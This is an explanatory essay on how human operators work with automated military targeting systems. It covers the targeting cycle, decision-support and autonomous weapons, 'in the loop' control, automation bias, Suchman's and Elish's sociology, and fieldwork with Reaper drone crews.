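# How Human Operators Work with Automated Targeting Systems

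## Targeting systems and the people who operate them

An automated targeting system is a computer system that does part of the work of finding, identifying, ranking or engaging military targets. Some only sort drone video or suggest entries for a target list, while others can launch an interceptor at an incoming missile without waiting for a command. The operators of these systems are the analysts, sensor operators, pilots, air defence crews and approving commanders who contribute to the decision to attack.

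A person can approve an attack after an hour of study or after a few seconds' glance at a screen, and both approvals look the same in the log. Public debate about automated targeting systems tends to focus on whether a human approves the attack, but it is harder to determine when the person approving a lethal decision is actually making it.

### One strike through the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle, also called the kill chain, is the sequence from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. In US usage it has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) traces this list to an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the US Air Force Chief of Staff. He predicted that early in the 21st century forces would be able to find, fix, track and target "anything that moves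 on the surface of the Earth". "Engage" and "assess" came later.

*JP 3-60* (2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual on joint targeting, places these six steps inside a larger and slower cycle. Staffs first settle the commander's objectives, develop and rank targets, and match weapons to them. The commander then approves, rejects or amends the resulting list. Doing this work ahead of time is called deliberate targeting. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2021) gives 72 to 96 hours as the usual time for building one day's order of missions. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up after that order has gone out, and staff may have to finish it in minutes.

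In an invented example of dynamic targeting, a truck-mounted rocket launcher has fired on a base and driven away, and an armed drone is searching the farmland and small towns nearby. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 report that Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes each kind of software in the example, though a real unit might have only some of these kinds.

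In the find stage, a sensor operator steers the drone's camera while an analyst, possibly on another continent, watches the video. Recognition software compares shapes in the picture with known types of vehicle, or flags whatever departs from a normal pattern. The analyst sees a box around a truck beside a warehouse, perhaps with a confidence figure, but nothing marks objects the software missed. She can discard the detection, keep looking, pass it to the slower deliberate process, or send it forward as a target that needs quick action.

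In the **fix** step, the staff have to establish what the truck is and exactly where it is. The combat operations division, the part of the air operations centre that runs the current day's missions, may reassign a second sensor from another task. Fusion software matches a radar return to the camera image and displays the two uncertain signals as one symbol on a map.

This step is supposed to produce positive identification, the level of certainty that the rules require before operators treat an object or person as a lawful target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff publish a looser definition, which lists ways to identify a target (visual recognition, electronic sensors, friend-or-foe signals and other physics-based techniques) but sets no threshold of certainty. Because visual recognition is only one of the listed methods, a target can be positively identified without a person having seen it. Allies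 have also differed over timing. Italy entered a reservation to NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine, holding that only dynamic targeting always requires positive identification during mission execution.

**Track.** As the truck drives into a town, tracking software keeps a marker on it and may follow it from one camera's view to the next. The sensor operator watches the marker and has to notice if it jumps to a different truck. If the track breaks, the crew will probably have to fix the target again, and perhaps find it again.

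**Target.** At this stage someone decides whether to attack. Staff in the operations centre check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement (orders that set out when forces may fire). Software can propose which aircraft and weapon to use and produce a collateral damage estimate, a score for the likely harm to civilians. The approving commander sees a few options, the score, a map and perhaps the live video. In many armed forces, a request with a score above a set threshold goes to someone more senior.

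The score has limits that the screen does not show. US investigators of a 2015 strike in Raqqa, Syria, noted that the estimation method leaves out secondary explosions, which would matter a good deal for a truck full of rockets. Staff can also alter the strike plan until the score falls. They may do this in good faith, to spare civilians, but Holland Michel points out in the ICRC report that adjusting the plan can take the place of asking whether to strike at all.

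**Engage.** The drone's crew must receive and understand the order. They confirm that the target is hostile, watch for changes such as people walking up to the truck, and release the weapon. They see the truck through a single camera, and most of what they know about why it is a target came from other people. The U.S. Air Force normally leaves the authority to engage with the crew for missions planned in advance, but in this case the operations centre gave the approval. Because this drone carries both the camera and the missile, doctrine would also have allowed a much shorter process, with most of the steps done on that one aircraft and only abbreviated coordination.

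In the assess stage, an analyst replays the video, and damage-detection software may compare images from before and after the attack. The first report confirms where the weapon hit and gives an initial estimate of the damage. Staff generally do not recommend a second attack based on that report alone, although a confirmed miss can justify one.

The commander approved destroying the truck after an analyst had accepted the box, someone had accepted the fused symbol, and a sensor operator had trusted the marker through the town. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) describe the decision to use force as a series of interdependent decisions by several people. Here, each person relied on the previous person's output, and the commander was mostly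 judging a summary.

Software can also remove some of those people from the process. Holland Michel argues that when one tool merges several steps, the only judgement left to the remaining person is whether to rely on the tool. He cites a study in which a planning aid cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. Staff presumably used to spend some of the lost hours checking each other's work.

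### Three arrangements

The software in the invented strike was a decision-support system, the first of three arrangements that are often confused. Such a system may describe a situation, predict what will happen next or recommend an action, including a target, and a person may accept or reject its output. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates these systems to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate decision trees. Developers now train many of them on data instead, which makes it harder for a user to tell why the system produced a particular output. Maven, the US programme begun in 2017 to analyse drone video by machine, is a decision-support system. If the software mistakes a farm vehicle for a launcher, the error causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

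Air defence works differently because operators may have only seconds to act. The US Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages the target itself. In automatic mode, the crew supervises and intervenes if something looks wrong. The missile and radar are the same in both modes. Blanchard and Bruun use the Patriot to argue that the line between decision support and autonomous weapons depends on configuration, rules of engagement and command as much as on the machine. They seem to be right, which means we can learn little about what an army's operators do from a list of the systems it owns.

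The remaining arrangement is the autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. Before activating it, the operator chooses the types of target, the area and the duration, and judges that an attack on those terms would be lawful. The risk is that the scene then changes. For example, a road that was empty at launch may have a bus on it when the weapon arrives. Autonomy does not require artificial intelligence, and some classifications count landmines as autonomous weapons. It also comes in degrees. Wood and colleagues distinguish "last mile" targeting, where a weapon finishes an attack after losing contact with its operator, from weapons that run a whole engagement alone and from swarms that act in concert.

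According to Sari (2026), armed forces have so far used autonomous weapons mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. He expects better sensors and machine learning to widen the range of both targets and settings. Experience from air defence may therefore transfer badly to a weapon that searches for individual vehicles in a town.

### In the loop and on the loop

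Officials and campaigners usually describe the human's role as "in the loop" or "on the loop". A person is in the loop if they must authorise each attack, and on the loop if they supervise and can stop an attack that the system starts. The invented drone strike had humans in the loop, as does a Patriot in manual mode. A Patriot in automatic mode has a human on the loop. An autonomous weapon may have one too, but only while the operator has a working link and enough warning to use it.

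The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" indicate whether a person has a formal place in the targeting sequence, and very little else. Suppose two commanders must each approve every strike. One has forty minutes, the full video, a lawyer in the room and a record of refusing requests without trouble. The other has half a minute, a map symbol and a score, and a superior who wants to know why the last refusal took so long. Both are in the loop, but on any ordinary understanding of deciding, the first has a much better claim to have made the decision. Similarly, a supervisor on the loop can stop an attack, but that power is useful only if she can tell in the time available that the attack should be stopped.

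There is also no agreement about how much the loop includes. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) reject as too permissive a Dutch "wider loop" approach, in which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. Estonia and Finland instead pointed to the last human interaction with a weapon before it delivers force. An official who truthfully says that a human was in the loop could mean either. The dispute is part of a longer one about meaningful human control, a proposed standard that requires the human to have enough understanding, time and power to decide.

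Blanchard and Bruun describe an extreme case in which an operator passively approves whatever the software recommends, so that a decision-support system works in practice as an autonomous weapon. The formal sequence stays the same, but people and machine share the work differently. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman calls this sort of shift reconfiguration.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

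Operators approve passively partly because of pressure and haste. Automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, may also contribute. A person may act on wrong advice, as when the analyst accepts the box around the truck although the picture shows a water tanker, or miss something the machine did not flag, as when she overlooks a family behind the warehouse because no box appeared around them. The second error is easier to forget because there is no bad recommendation to point to afterwards.

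People also show algorithm aversion, which means rejecting a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. If the software has twice warned of civilians near a target and been wrong both times, the crew may ignore a correct third warning and kill people as a result. The ICRC report connects both excessive trust and algorithm aversion to recent experience. After a long run of correct outputs, operators tend to dismiss the possibility of a mistake, even when they know the system's error rate. After a single faulty output, they may start to disregard good ones.

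Both definitions compare reliance with accuracy, so an approval rate alone cannot establish either error. An officer who accepts 95 of 100 recommendations may be approving them without checking, or may be checking each one carefully and using a system that is right 95 times in 100. Distinguishing the two requires knowing which recommendations were wrong and whether the officer rejected those. Holland Michel adds that few studies have looked at how people use machine-learning tools of this kind, fewer have done so in military settings, and fewer still in decisions to use force.

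### What outsiders can see

Secrecy is a large part of the reason. The public manuals describe how staffs should work but leave out the detail. The U.S. Air Force refers readers to documents that require a military access card for fuller procedures. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), which the US services share for strikes like the invented one above, has restricted distribution and appendices on a classified network. Wood and colleagues concede that writing about some military systems takes educated guesswork.

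Most researchers therefore never watch a live targeting decision, still less one they could compare with the truth about the target. What they have instead is several partial kinds of evidence:

- Sociologists have developed theories of how people and machines act together, which help in describing a shared decision.
- Fieldworkers have studied how drone crews watch, talk and come to agree on what they are seeing.
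- Researchers and reporters have gathered accounts of the staffs who use targeting software at headquarters.
- Accident investigators have reconstructed how air defence crews came to fire on the wrong aircraft.
- Military records of mistaken strikes, together with counts of civilian deaths, document what happened on the ground.
- Israeli intelligence staff have given testimony, much of it anonymous, about target selection in Gaza.
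- Drone operators in Ukraine have described working with partly automated weapons during a war.
- Experimenters and survey researchers have put invented decisions to soldiers and officers, under conditions they can control.
- Laws and military rules set out the duties that an operator is supposed to carry out.

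## Sociological theories of people and machines acting together

Much of the sociological writing on targeting software goes back to a study of people trying to make photocopies. In the early 1980s Xerox sold a large copier with many features, and advertised it with a figure in a white lab coat who told buyers they only had to press the green button. Customers complained that the machine was too complicated. Lucy Suchman, then a doctoral student in anthropology at the company's Palo Alto Research Center, persuaded her colleagues to install the copier there and filmed co-workers trying to use it.

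These co-workers were scientists and engineers, and they struggled too. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the expanded 2007 edition of her book on the study, Suchman attributes their trouble to unfamiliarity with this particular machine. She thought that better instructions would help, but that users would always have to work out what an instruction meant for the copier in front of them.

Her colleagues tried to solve the problem by building a prototype "expert help system", which represented the user's goal and the steps towards it, and displayed instructions based on them. Suchman then filmed a second series of sessions, in which people, including eminent computer scientists, worked with the prototype's help.

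The prototype could register only actions that changed the machine's state, such as pressing a button. It could not detect what the users said to each other, where they looked or what they believed they were copying. Suchman's transcripts list the actions the machine could detect in columns beside those it could not, so that a reader can find where the users' understanding of the job stopped matching the procedure the machine was following. Sometimes users took a normal response for a sign of error, which she called a false alarm. In a "garden path", a user's mistaken action was also a valid step in another procedure. The machine moved on, and the users took its next instruction as confirmation that they had done the right thing.

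People readily find sense in a machine's responses, even where there is none. Suchman's thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students put yes-or-no questions about their personal problems to a supposed counsellor in another room, who answered at random. The students took the answers as deliberate advice, and when two answers conflicted, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in between. An analyst who sees a confidence figure beside a truck on a screen may likewise imagine a reason for it that played no part in the software's calculation.

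The help system's designers had assumed that people act by carrying out plans. Suchman thinks this confuses plans with actions. A plan made in advance has to be vague because the planner cannot foresee the circumstances, and a plan reconstructed afterwards leaves out the improvising. Suchman compares a plan to a map, which can omit most of the terrain because the traveller can also see it directly. Plans are therefore resources for action and do not determine it.

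The six steps of the targeting cycle are a plan in this sense, and so are rules of engagement. In *Openings*, Suchman (2018) applies this idea to the laws of war, which presuppose the comprehension and judgement needed to apply them but do not supply either. An order to hold fire if civilians approach the truck does not help a crew that cannot tell who is approaching.

Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, counts Suchman's book as a landmark among challenges to cognitive science and to the stronger claims for artificial intelligence. Its evidence is narrow, however. Suchman calls the study a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry into how people follow instructions, not how they make copies in an ordinary office. Targeting staff also get training on their systems, which should remove some of the trouble that unfamiliarity caused in the study, but training would not give the software any more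 access to what its operators are thinking.

### Reconfiguration

The 2007 edition keeps the original text almost unchanged and adds new chapters around it. In these chapters, Suchman focuses less on whether humans and machines are alike than on how people draw the boundary between them in a particular situation, and with what consequences. In her talk *Feminist Research at the Digital/Material Boundary* (2016), she explains that configuring humans and machines means figuring them together, by arranging who does what and by picturing and describing them in a certain way. Reconfiguring them changes the arrangement, the description or both.

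In the late 1990s Suchman and her colleagues filmed a civil engineer, Andrea, designing a road interchange for a new bridge in the San Francisco Bay Area. Andrea had walked the site, attended community meetings and read the reports, and she used what she had learned when she worked on the drawing at her workstation. The drawing also let her do things with the interchange that she could not have done on foot. Without the site visits she would presumably have judged the drawing less well, and an analyst who has seen a town only through drone video is in roughly the same position.

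Suppose an analyst used to search the video and now reviews boxes the software has drawn. Her job title and place in the loop are the same, but she now accepts or discards detections, and whoever set the detection threshold helps determine what is found. An official account in which the software recommends and the commander decides leaves out the person who set the threshold. A researcher using the concept would compare the work before and after the system arrived, then compare both with how the organisation describes them.

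But almost any new tool reconfigures something. The concept helps researchers decide where to look, though it doesn't let them predict whether the new arrangement will be better or worse at telling rocket launchers from farm trucks.

### Two senses of accuracy

Suchman takes up that question in *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy*, her 2020 article on the drone-video programme Maven. She starts from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of nuclear missile guidance, in which accuracy meant that a missile fired from thousands of miles away would land on its designated target. Whether the target was the right one was a separate question. Suchman argues that advocates of drones and automated targeting treat a weapon's reliability in hitting its designated point as evidence that the people there are lawful targets. One of her examples is John Brennan, President Obama's counterterrorism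 adviser, who suggested in 2012 that, because remotely piloted aircraft were so precise, no earlier weapon had allowed a better distinction between an al-Qaeda terrorist and innocent civilians.

Better aim cannot correct a bad choice of target. In a hypothetical case, staff designate 100 trucks as rocket launchers, of which 60 are launchers and 40 are farm trucks. They fire one missile at each truck, and each missile has a 50% chance of hitting, whichever kind of truck it is aimed at.

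| Change | Launchers hit | Farm trucks hit | Farm trucks as a share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: missile hits 50% of the time, 60 designations correct | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Better missile: hits 90% of the time, 60 designations correct | 54 | 36 | 40% |
| Better identification: missile hits 50% of the time, 90 designations correct | 45 | 5 | 10% |

The better missile destroys 24 more launchers and 16 more farm trucks, and the share of wrong hits stays the same. The example leaves out that a more reliable missile misses less often and can carry a smaller warhead, which makes people near the target safer, though not a farmer whose truck is mistaken for a launcher.

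Defenders of Maven could fairly reply that its software works on identification, not aim, but Suchman also questions the categories it uses. The public knew little more than that people had hand-labelled 150,000 images using 38 categories of object. A classifier could recognise pickup trucks correctly 99 times in 100 without establishing what makes one of them an "ISIS pickup truck", a phrase she takes from the press coverage. The answer has to come from other intelligence or from a profile, and she charges that US counterterrorism has relied largely on racial, ethnic and behavioural profiling.

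In support she cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's figures for US strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015. Of 3,341 people killed, the Bureau identified 52 as high-value targets and 724 as civilians or children. The remaining 2,565 appear only as "other", so outsiders could not say who three-quarters of the dead were. The figures all predate Maven, and they do not give an error rate because an unknown number of the others may have been fighters.

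### Situational awareness

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed Maven, said that drawing boxes around objects and tying them to map coordinates was "really increasing situational awareness". The definition of that term usually cited is from Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force. Her 1995 definition has three parts: perceiving the surrounding elements and events in time and space, understanding what they mean, and projecting their future status. An analyst with good situational awareness sees the truck beside the warehouse, recognizes it as the launcher that fired on the base, and expects it to head for the town.

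The three parts help distinguish one kind of failure from another. An analyst who never saw the truck needs different help from one who saw it and mistook it for a water tanker. Researchers can also measure each part. Endsley does this by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking the operators what is where, what it means and what will happen next.

Suchman objects that the definition assumes a "situation" that is complete before anyone observes it and that enough information could capture. Following Karen Barad, a physicist turned feminist theorist, she argues that the apparatus (the sensors, software, categories and people together) helps determine what there is to be aware of. Her best example is activity-based intelligence, a US approach that looks for enemies by their behaviour when their appearance doesn't distinguish them. Its promoters treat motion as the first indication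 of activity, and the software counts changes between video frames as motion. "Activity" then comes to mean whatever an algorithm can detect from above, which excludes people sitting and talking indoors.

The objection is stronger for some facts than for others. Endsley's model seems adequate for the question of whether a truck carries rockets, because the answer does not depend on what the camera shows. But whether the driver is an "associate" of an armed group depends heavily on how someone has defined association, and a crew could be aware of everything on the display even if that definition was bad. Endsley's freeze technique would not reveal this problem, because the experimenters wrote the scenario and so already know the right answers, which nobody knows in an operation.

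### Distributed cognition and distributed agency

Endsley's definition starts with what one person perceives and understands. Edwin Hutchins, an anthropologist who studied navigation teams on US Navy ships, treated the whole team and its instruments as the unit of study. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he describes how a team finds its ship's position close to shore. Sailors on either side of the ship take bearings on landmarks and report them by telephone. A recorder writes them down, and a plotter draws each one as a line on the chart. The lines cross at the ship's position. Hutchins calls this distributed cognition, because the team and its tools together work out something that no member works out alone.

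If one of three bearings plotted on a chart is wrong, the lines usually form a triangle instead of meeting at a point, so the plotter can see that there is an error. Many targeting displays lack this property. When fusion software reduces two doubtful signals to one symbol, any disagreement between them may disappear before anyone sees it. A researcher applying Hutchins to the truck strike would trace the analyst's judgment that the truck was "probably" a launcher through the next message, the map and the commander's briefing, to find out how it changed and where the "probably" was lost.

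In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), Ingvild Bode, a professor of international relations at the University of Southern Denmark, describes human agency as the capacity to decide and act. She argues that in practice people and systems come to share it. Since this distributed agency arises when they interact, studying either alone will miss it. She places practices along a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human agency to those that leave more to the machine.

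Bode argues against dividing work by listing what humans and machines each do better, a habit she finds in US and British military writing. Handing a task to a machine changes the work left for the human. If software does the searching, for example, the human has to stay alert for its rare mistakes, which people do badly.

In her later speaking notes for UN consultations in Geneva, *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)* (2026), Bode calls human control nominal when people appear to exercise it but lack the time, information or cognitive capacity to do so. An observer could look for these problems by recording how long an approval took, what the approver could see or check against another source, and how many other decisions the approver was handling. Bode also recommends that operators have ways to contest an output. An observer could record how often they did so and what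 happened to the target afterwards.

The spectrum has no scale, so two researchers could put the same headquarters at different points on it. Distributed agency also complicates accountability, because if a decision belongs to a network, each person in it can say the decision was not quite theirs. In *Openings*, Suchman asks for an account of agency that treats humans and technologies as inseparable and still lets us hold the central human actors accountable, but it is not obvious how to do both.

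### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a shared action goes wrong in her cases, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation rather than the person.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which the autopilot needed, so the crew had to take control. The two junior pilots had mostly flown aircraft that they monitored more than they steered. One of them pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel through his control stick what the other was doing. At the steepest angles, the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the correct response, but it set the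 warning off again. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze.

French investigators listed several causes, including training and the system's feedback. American news reports focused on the pilots, and a typical one did not mention until its second half that Airbus had already begun replacing that type of sensor. Elish, who does not claim that the pilots flew well, argues that automation had spread control across people and software while US aviation rules and courts continued to hold the pilot in command responsible.

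Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the malfunction. The harm came to light slowly, and inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the press reported it. Elish infers that crumple zones are likely to form right after a highly publicised accident. Her comparison also suggests that they are likely to form when operators could tell that something was wrong but were badly placed to fix it, and when the equipment had worked as designed.

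After a mistaken strike, a researcher would reconstruct who could have changed the outcome at each stage and compare them with the people the armed forces punished. The reconstruction has to be independent of the blame, or every blamed operator will look like a crumple zone, including a careless one who had the time, video and authority to change the outcome. Elish's main cases are also civilian, and she concentrates on American press coverage. Armed forces often investigate their own strikes in private, and both the operator and the machine may escape blame.

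### Cheaper prediction and scarcer judgement

Bode and Elish both describe people who have less control than their formal role suggests. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, instead expect reliance on machines to make people more important. They argue that machine learning lowers the cost of prediction, which raises the value of the good data and clear human judgement that prediction must be combined with.

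They define prediction as "the process of filling in missing information", as they also do in a paper for Brookings (2020). This includes recognising a truck in a blurred image and estimating where it will go next. An article from Georgia Tech sets out the whole scheme, which divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Judgement means working out the best way to act, given one's goals and values.

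Lindsay's later article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, explains the economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more butter and jam, and when prediction gets easier, demand grows for the things used with it. He doubts that war will supply those things as readily as commerce does, since wars are rare and unpredictable, which leaves few chances to train a system, and the confusion of war spoils the data. He also cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who observed in the 1980s that military software became reliable because people repaired it in the field. The armed forces flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam still had debugging notes on their walls.

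Even if automation makes human judgement more valuable, people may not exercise more of it. Suppose a senior officer has ten hours a day for approving targets. When her analysts could find ten targets a day, she had an hour for each. With software that finds a hundred, she has six minutes, though each minute of her judgement is more valuable than before. Goldfarb and Lindsay could therefore be right about the value of judgement while Bode is right that control is becoming nominal. In practice, it matters whether the headquarters appoints nine more officers or lets this one skim, and an observer could find that out.

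Prediction and judgement may also not separate cleanly. Someone has to decide whether the software flags a truck that is 60 per cent likely to be a launcher, or only one that is 90 per cent likely. That choice depends on how bad it is to miss a launcher compared with wrongly flagging a farmer's truck, so it is judgement on Goldfarb and Lindsay's own definition. An engineer may have made it months before the officer used the system. Their scheme can accommodate this, but then part of the judgement belongs to someone nobody thinks of as a decision-maker. Suchman would probably add that defining a category such as "militant" already involves judgement, before any software applies it.

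### Which of Suchman's claims observation could refute

The copier study is persuasive because Suchman recorded both what the users did and what the machine registered. She has no comparable record for targeting. In *Openings* she writes that she had spent her life avoiding contact with military worlds, and that she began studying them partly by reading and engaging with other people's work. She later studied a simulation project for military training, but her article on Maven draws on official memoranda, press interviews and other people's research, including Lindsay's fieldwork in Iraq and analyses of a 2010 strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. It reports no observation of an analyst using the software. Such access was hardly available, since the Pentagon claimed that all 5,000 documents on Google's work for Maven were exempt from release.

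*Tracking and Targeting* (Suchman, Follis and Weber, 2017) similarly draws on the leaked video of a 2007 US helicopter attack in Baghdad and the testimony of a soldier who was there. The crew mistook two journalists' cameras for weapons, which fits Suchman's view that people see what their categories prepare them to see. But the crew apparently made this mistake without any recognition software, so a machine would not need to be very accurate to do better than they did.

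The distinction between the two senses of accuracy is a matter of logic and arithmetic, so no strike record could refute it. The claim that officials confuse the two can be tested against official justifications. Brennan's speech is one example of the confusion, but a wider review might find that most justifications keep the two senses apart. The view that no situation exists apart from the apparatus that represents it is philosophical, and no observation could settle it, but it raises the useful question of which people and activities the sensors cannot detect.

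In 2016 Suchman testified at UN talks on autonomous weapons that machines could not have the situational awareness that lawful killing requires. Two years later she wrote that artificial intelligence lacked the necessary comprehension and judgement "now and for the foreseeable future". A trial could test that forecast by giving a system and a group of experienced analysts the same unfamiliar scenes, chosen from cases in which investigators later established who was fighting, and comparing their errors. Suchman might reply that the investigators' verdicts also rest on contestable categories. She would be right in some cases, but if she gave that reply every time, no result could count against her forecast.

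Her most testable claim is that automating the analysis of drone data "can only serve to exacerbate" operations that already profile people and kill the wrong people. The claim would be false if units with the software misidentified a smaller share of their targets than comparable units without it, and did not kill more civilians overall by striking more often. Testing this would require records of who each target turned out to be, which armed forces rarely release and in many cases may never have collected.

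## Fieldwork with drone crews

Suchman wrote about drone video but could not watch anyone analyse it. Timothy Cullen had better access because he was a US Air Force fighter pilot. For his 2011 MIT doctoral thesis, *The MQ-9 Reaper remotely piloted aircraft*, he studied the crews of the Reaper, a large armed drone that is newer and more complex than the Predator. The geographer Derek Gregory describes the research in *Predatory networks*, on his site Geographical Imaginations. In 2009 and 2010, Cullen interviewed 50 pilots, 26 sensor operators, 13 mission intelligence coordinators and 8 imagery analysts, and watched training missions at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico. He drew on Suchman's work and on Hutchins's work on ship navigation, and traced how information passed between people and equipment.

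Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", came from outside the armed forces. For her dissertation, *24/7* (2018), she did fourteen months of fieldwork between 2010 and 2015 at six places in the United States. She talked to Air Force officers, veterans, defence contractors and engineers, and attended industry conferences, job fairs and protests.

The crews in both studies controlled an aircraft from thousands of miles away and worked out what its camera was showing mostly by looking and asking. Automation helped to fly the aircraft but did little of the identifying.

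### Keeping a camera on a truck

Suppose a Reaper crew in Nevada has orders to follow a pickup truck leaving a compound in Afghanistan. A launch crew in the region has already launched the aircraft and handed it over by satellite link, as CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc* describes. The Nevada crew sits in a ground control station, a dark, cold room with at least six screens showing maps, video, flight data and chat windows.

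The pilot has to keep the aircraft where the camera can see the truck. He can use the autopilot, but crews also have a joystick and throttle and actually fly the aircraft, a Predator pilot told Aviation Today (2017). If the truck is heading for a row of tall buildings, he may need to move the aircraft before they block the view.

The sensor operator steers the camera. According to sUAS News' *Americas Military* (2013), she also controls the lasers and talks to troops, commanders and intelligence specialists while she works. When she follows a truck, she has to decide how far to zoom in. A close view shows who gets out, but a wide view makes the truck easier to find again if she loses it.

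The mission intelligence coordinator, the third member of the crew, handles much of the communication with people outside it. Analysts in places like Florida and Virginia study the video, and a ground commander in Afghanistan may have asked for the truck to be followed. If the crew might attack, military lawyers help assess the target. The pilot releases the missile once he has authorisation, but Rinehart (2026), in *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, notes that in many cases the sensor operator guides it to the target.

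Suppose the truck goes under a bridge and two similar trucks come out. The sensor operator has a second or two to choose which one to follow. The pilot may be checking his fuel, and the coordinator may be reading a message. If she picks the wrong truck and nobody replays the video, everything people later say about "the truck" will combine one driver's history with another's position. The commander who approves the strike will be relying on her choice and may not know she made it.

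The Los Angeles Times' *Air Force works to instill 'warrior culture' in drone crews* reported in 2010 that the Air Force had changed how it trained sensor operators. They had previously trained for nine months to interpret video and satellite pictures, but they turned out to have no time to analyse imagery in flight, so new recruits learned to be members of an aircrew instead. This seems sensible, but it left more of the interpretation to people who could not move the camera themselves. British crews also rely on a separate specialist. Forces News' *Reaper drone and analyst behind RAF's lethal unmanned aerial weapon* includes a data analyst among the people involved in a decision to fire.

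### Working around the equipment

The first Predator crews played a much smaller part in decisions, and Cullen calls such a crew "a passive source of data". Over the Balkans in the 1990s, the pilot mainly programmed the autopilot to fly from one target to the next, while two sensor operators found each target and recorded it. A planning cell in a tent outside gave them a list of 50 to 300 things to photograph. The ground control station was not cleared to handle classified information, so the two groups talked through the tent flaps or by telephone.

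By his account, the crews and their commanders did a lot to change this. In 2002 and 2003, pilots and sensor operators returning from work with the CIA persuaded the Air Force to run most missions from Nevada, where crews would have better access to secure intelligence. A coordinator inside the station replaced the planning cell. Commanders visited Iraq and Afghanistan to get to know the troops their crews would support.

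General Atomics, the manufacturer, originally designed the control station to stand alone, with no two-way communication between the crew and other teams on the mission. Crews added text chat and voice links and regularly kept in touch with soldiers on the ground. They had no proper manuals in the early years, so they passed on what they knew in person. Suchman had noticed other settings where a machine appears to work by itself because the people who keep it working are out of sight, and Elish takes the crews' work as another example.

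These conversations mattered because the video was often ambiguous. Crews told Cullen that a mission was essentially about "building a picture" of what was going on, which required information from outside the aircraft. Even on scripted training missions, they looked at objects and asked "What is that?", then settled the answer with ground commanders, intelligence analysts and others. Identification was therefore partly a negotiation, influenced by rank and personal relationships as well as what was on the screen.

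A negotiated picture can be wrong. Elish cites Mair and colleagues' analysis of a 2003 incident in Iraq, in which two American pilots mistook British vehicles for Iraqi ones carrying rocket launchers. The acronyms and professional talk that helped people agree quickly could also cause them to misunderstand each other. In the truck example, an analyst's suggestion might come back to her from the ground commander an hour later and look like independent confirmation.

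Cullen says that trust in automation, experience, skill and social interaction all affected how crews worked. His evidence suggests that these were hard to separate. Early Predators often crashed because the displays did not show whether the aircraft was stable, so pilots could not tell when to correct it. The control station was also prone to failure, and crews learned from experience how to manage it. They wanted exchanges with other people "in a form they could anticipate, understand, and evaluate". They seem to have relied on a source when they knew how it usually behaved and could check it. That is a better basis for trust than a long run of success, though Cullen did not measure how often their trust was correct.

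Some sensor operators came to feel that they had become the camera and were above the battlefield. Cullen calls this "remote presence" and thinks arming the Predator strengthened it, since crews could now act on what they saw and watch the result. He presents the change from collecting data to taking part in the fight as an achievement. It probably did help crews understand the video. But a crew that sees itself as part of the fight also has a stake in what the video turns out to show, as the crew in the 2010 Uruzgan strike did.

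### "Unmanned" aircraft and the status of their crews

Keeping a Predator or Reaper drone over an area for 24 hours takes four aircraft and 210 people, according to a count by the Air Force officer Michael Kreuzer, cited by Elish. Of these people, 61 work near the area of the flights and 149 work in the United States. In 2015 the Air Force had to reduce its planned number of drone flights because it had too few trained pilots.

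Elish argues that the word "unmanned" hides this work. People start to think of the aircraft as seeing and deciding, and of the image on the screen as a fact the machine has collected. They are then less likely to ask who thought a warm spot was a rifle, or whom that person consulted. She also worries that official plans based on the same idea will shape policies on the use of force.

The figure of 210 includes people who maintain the aircraft and its communications, so it isn't evidence that many people deliberated about a strike. Elish's point about hidden labour still holds, but most of that labour has little to do with choosing targets. The few people who can change the information used in an attack, or stop the attack, matter more to the question of who decides than the total does.

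The Air Force dislikes the usual terms too. Around 2010 it began using "remotely piloted aircraft", apparently to acknowledge the people involved. In *Consolidating the Revolution* (2017), Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objects that "drone" suggests an autonomy that these aircraft lack. One commander joked to Elish that he would end the interview if she used "the d-word".

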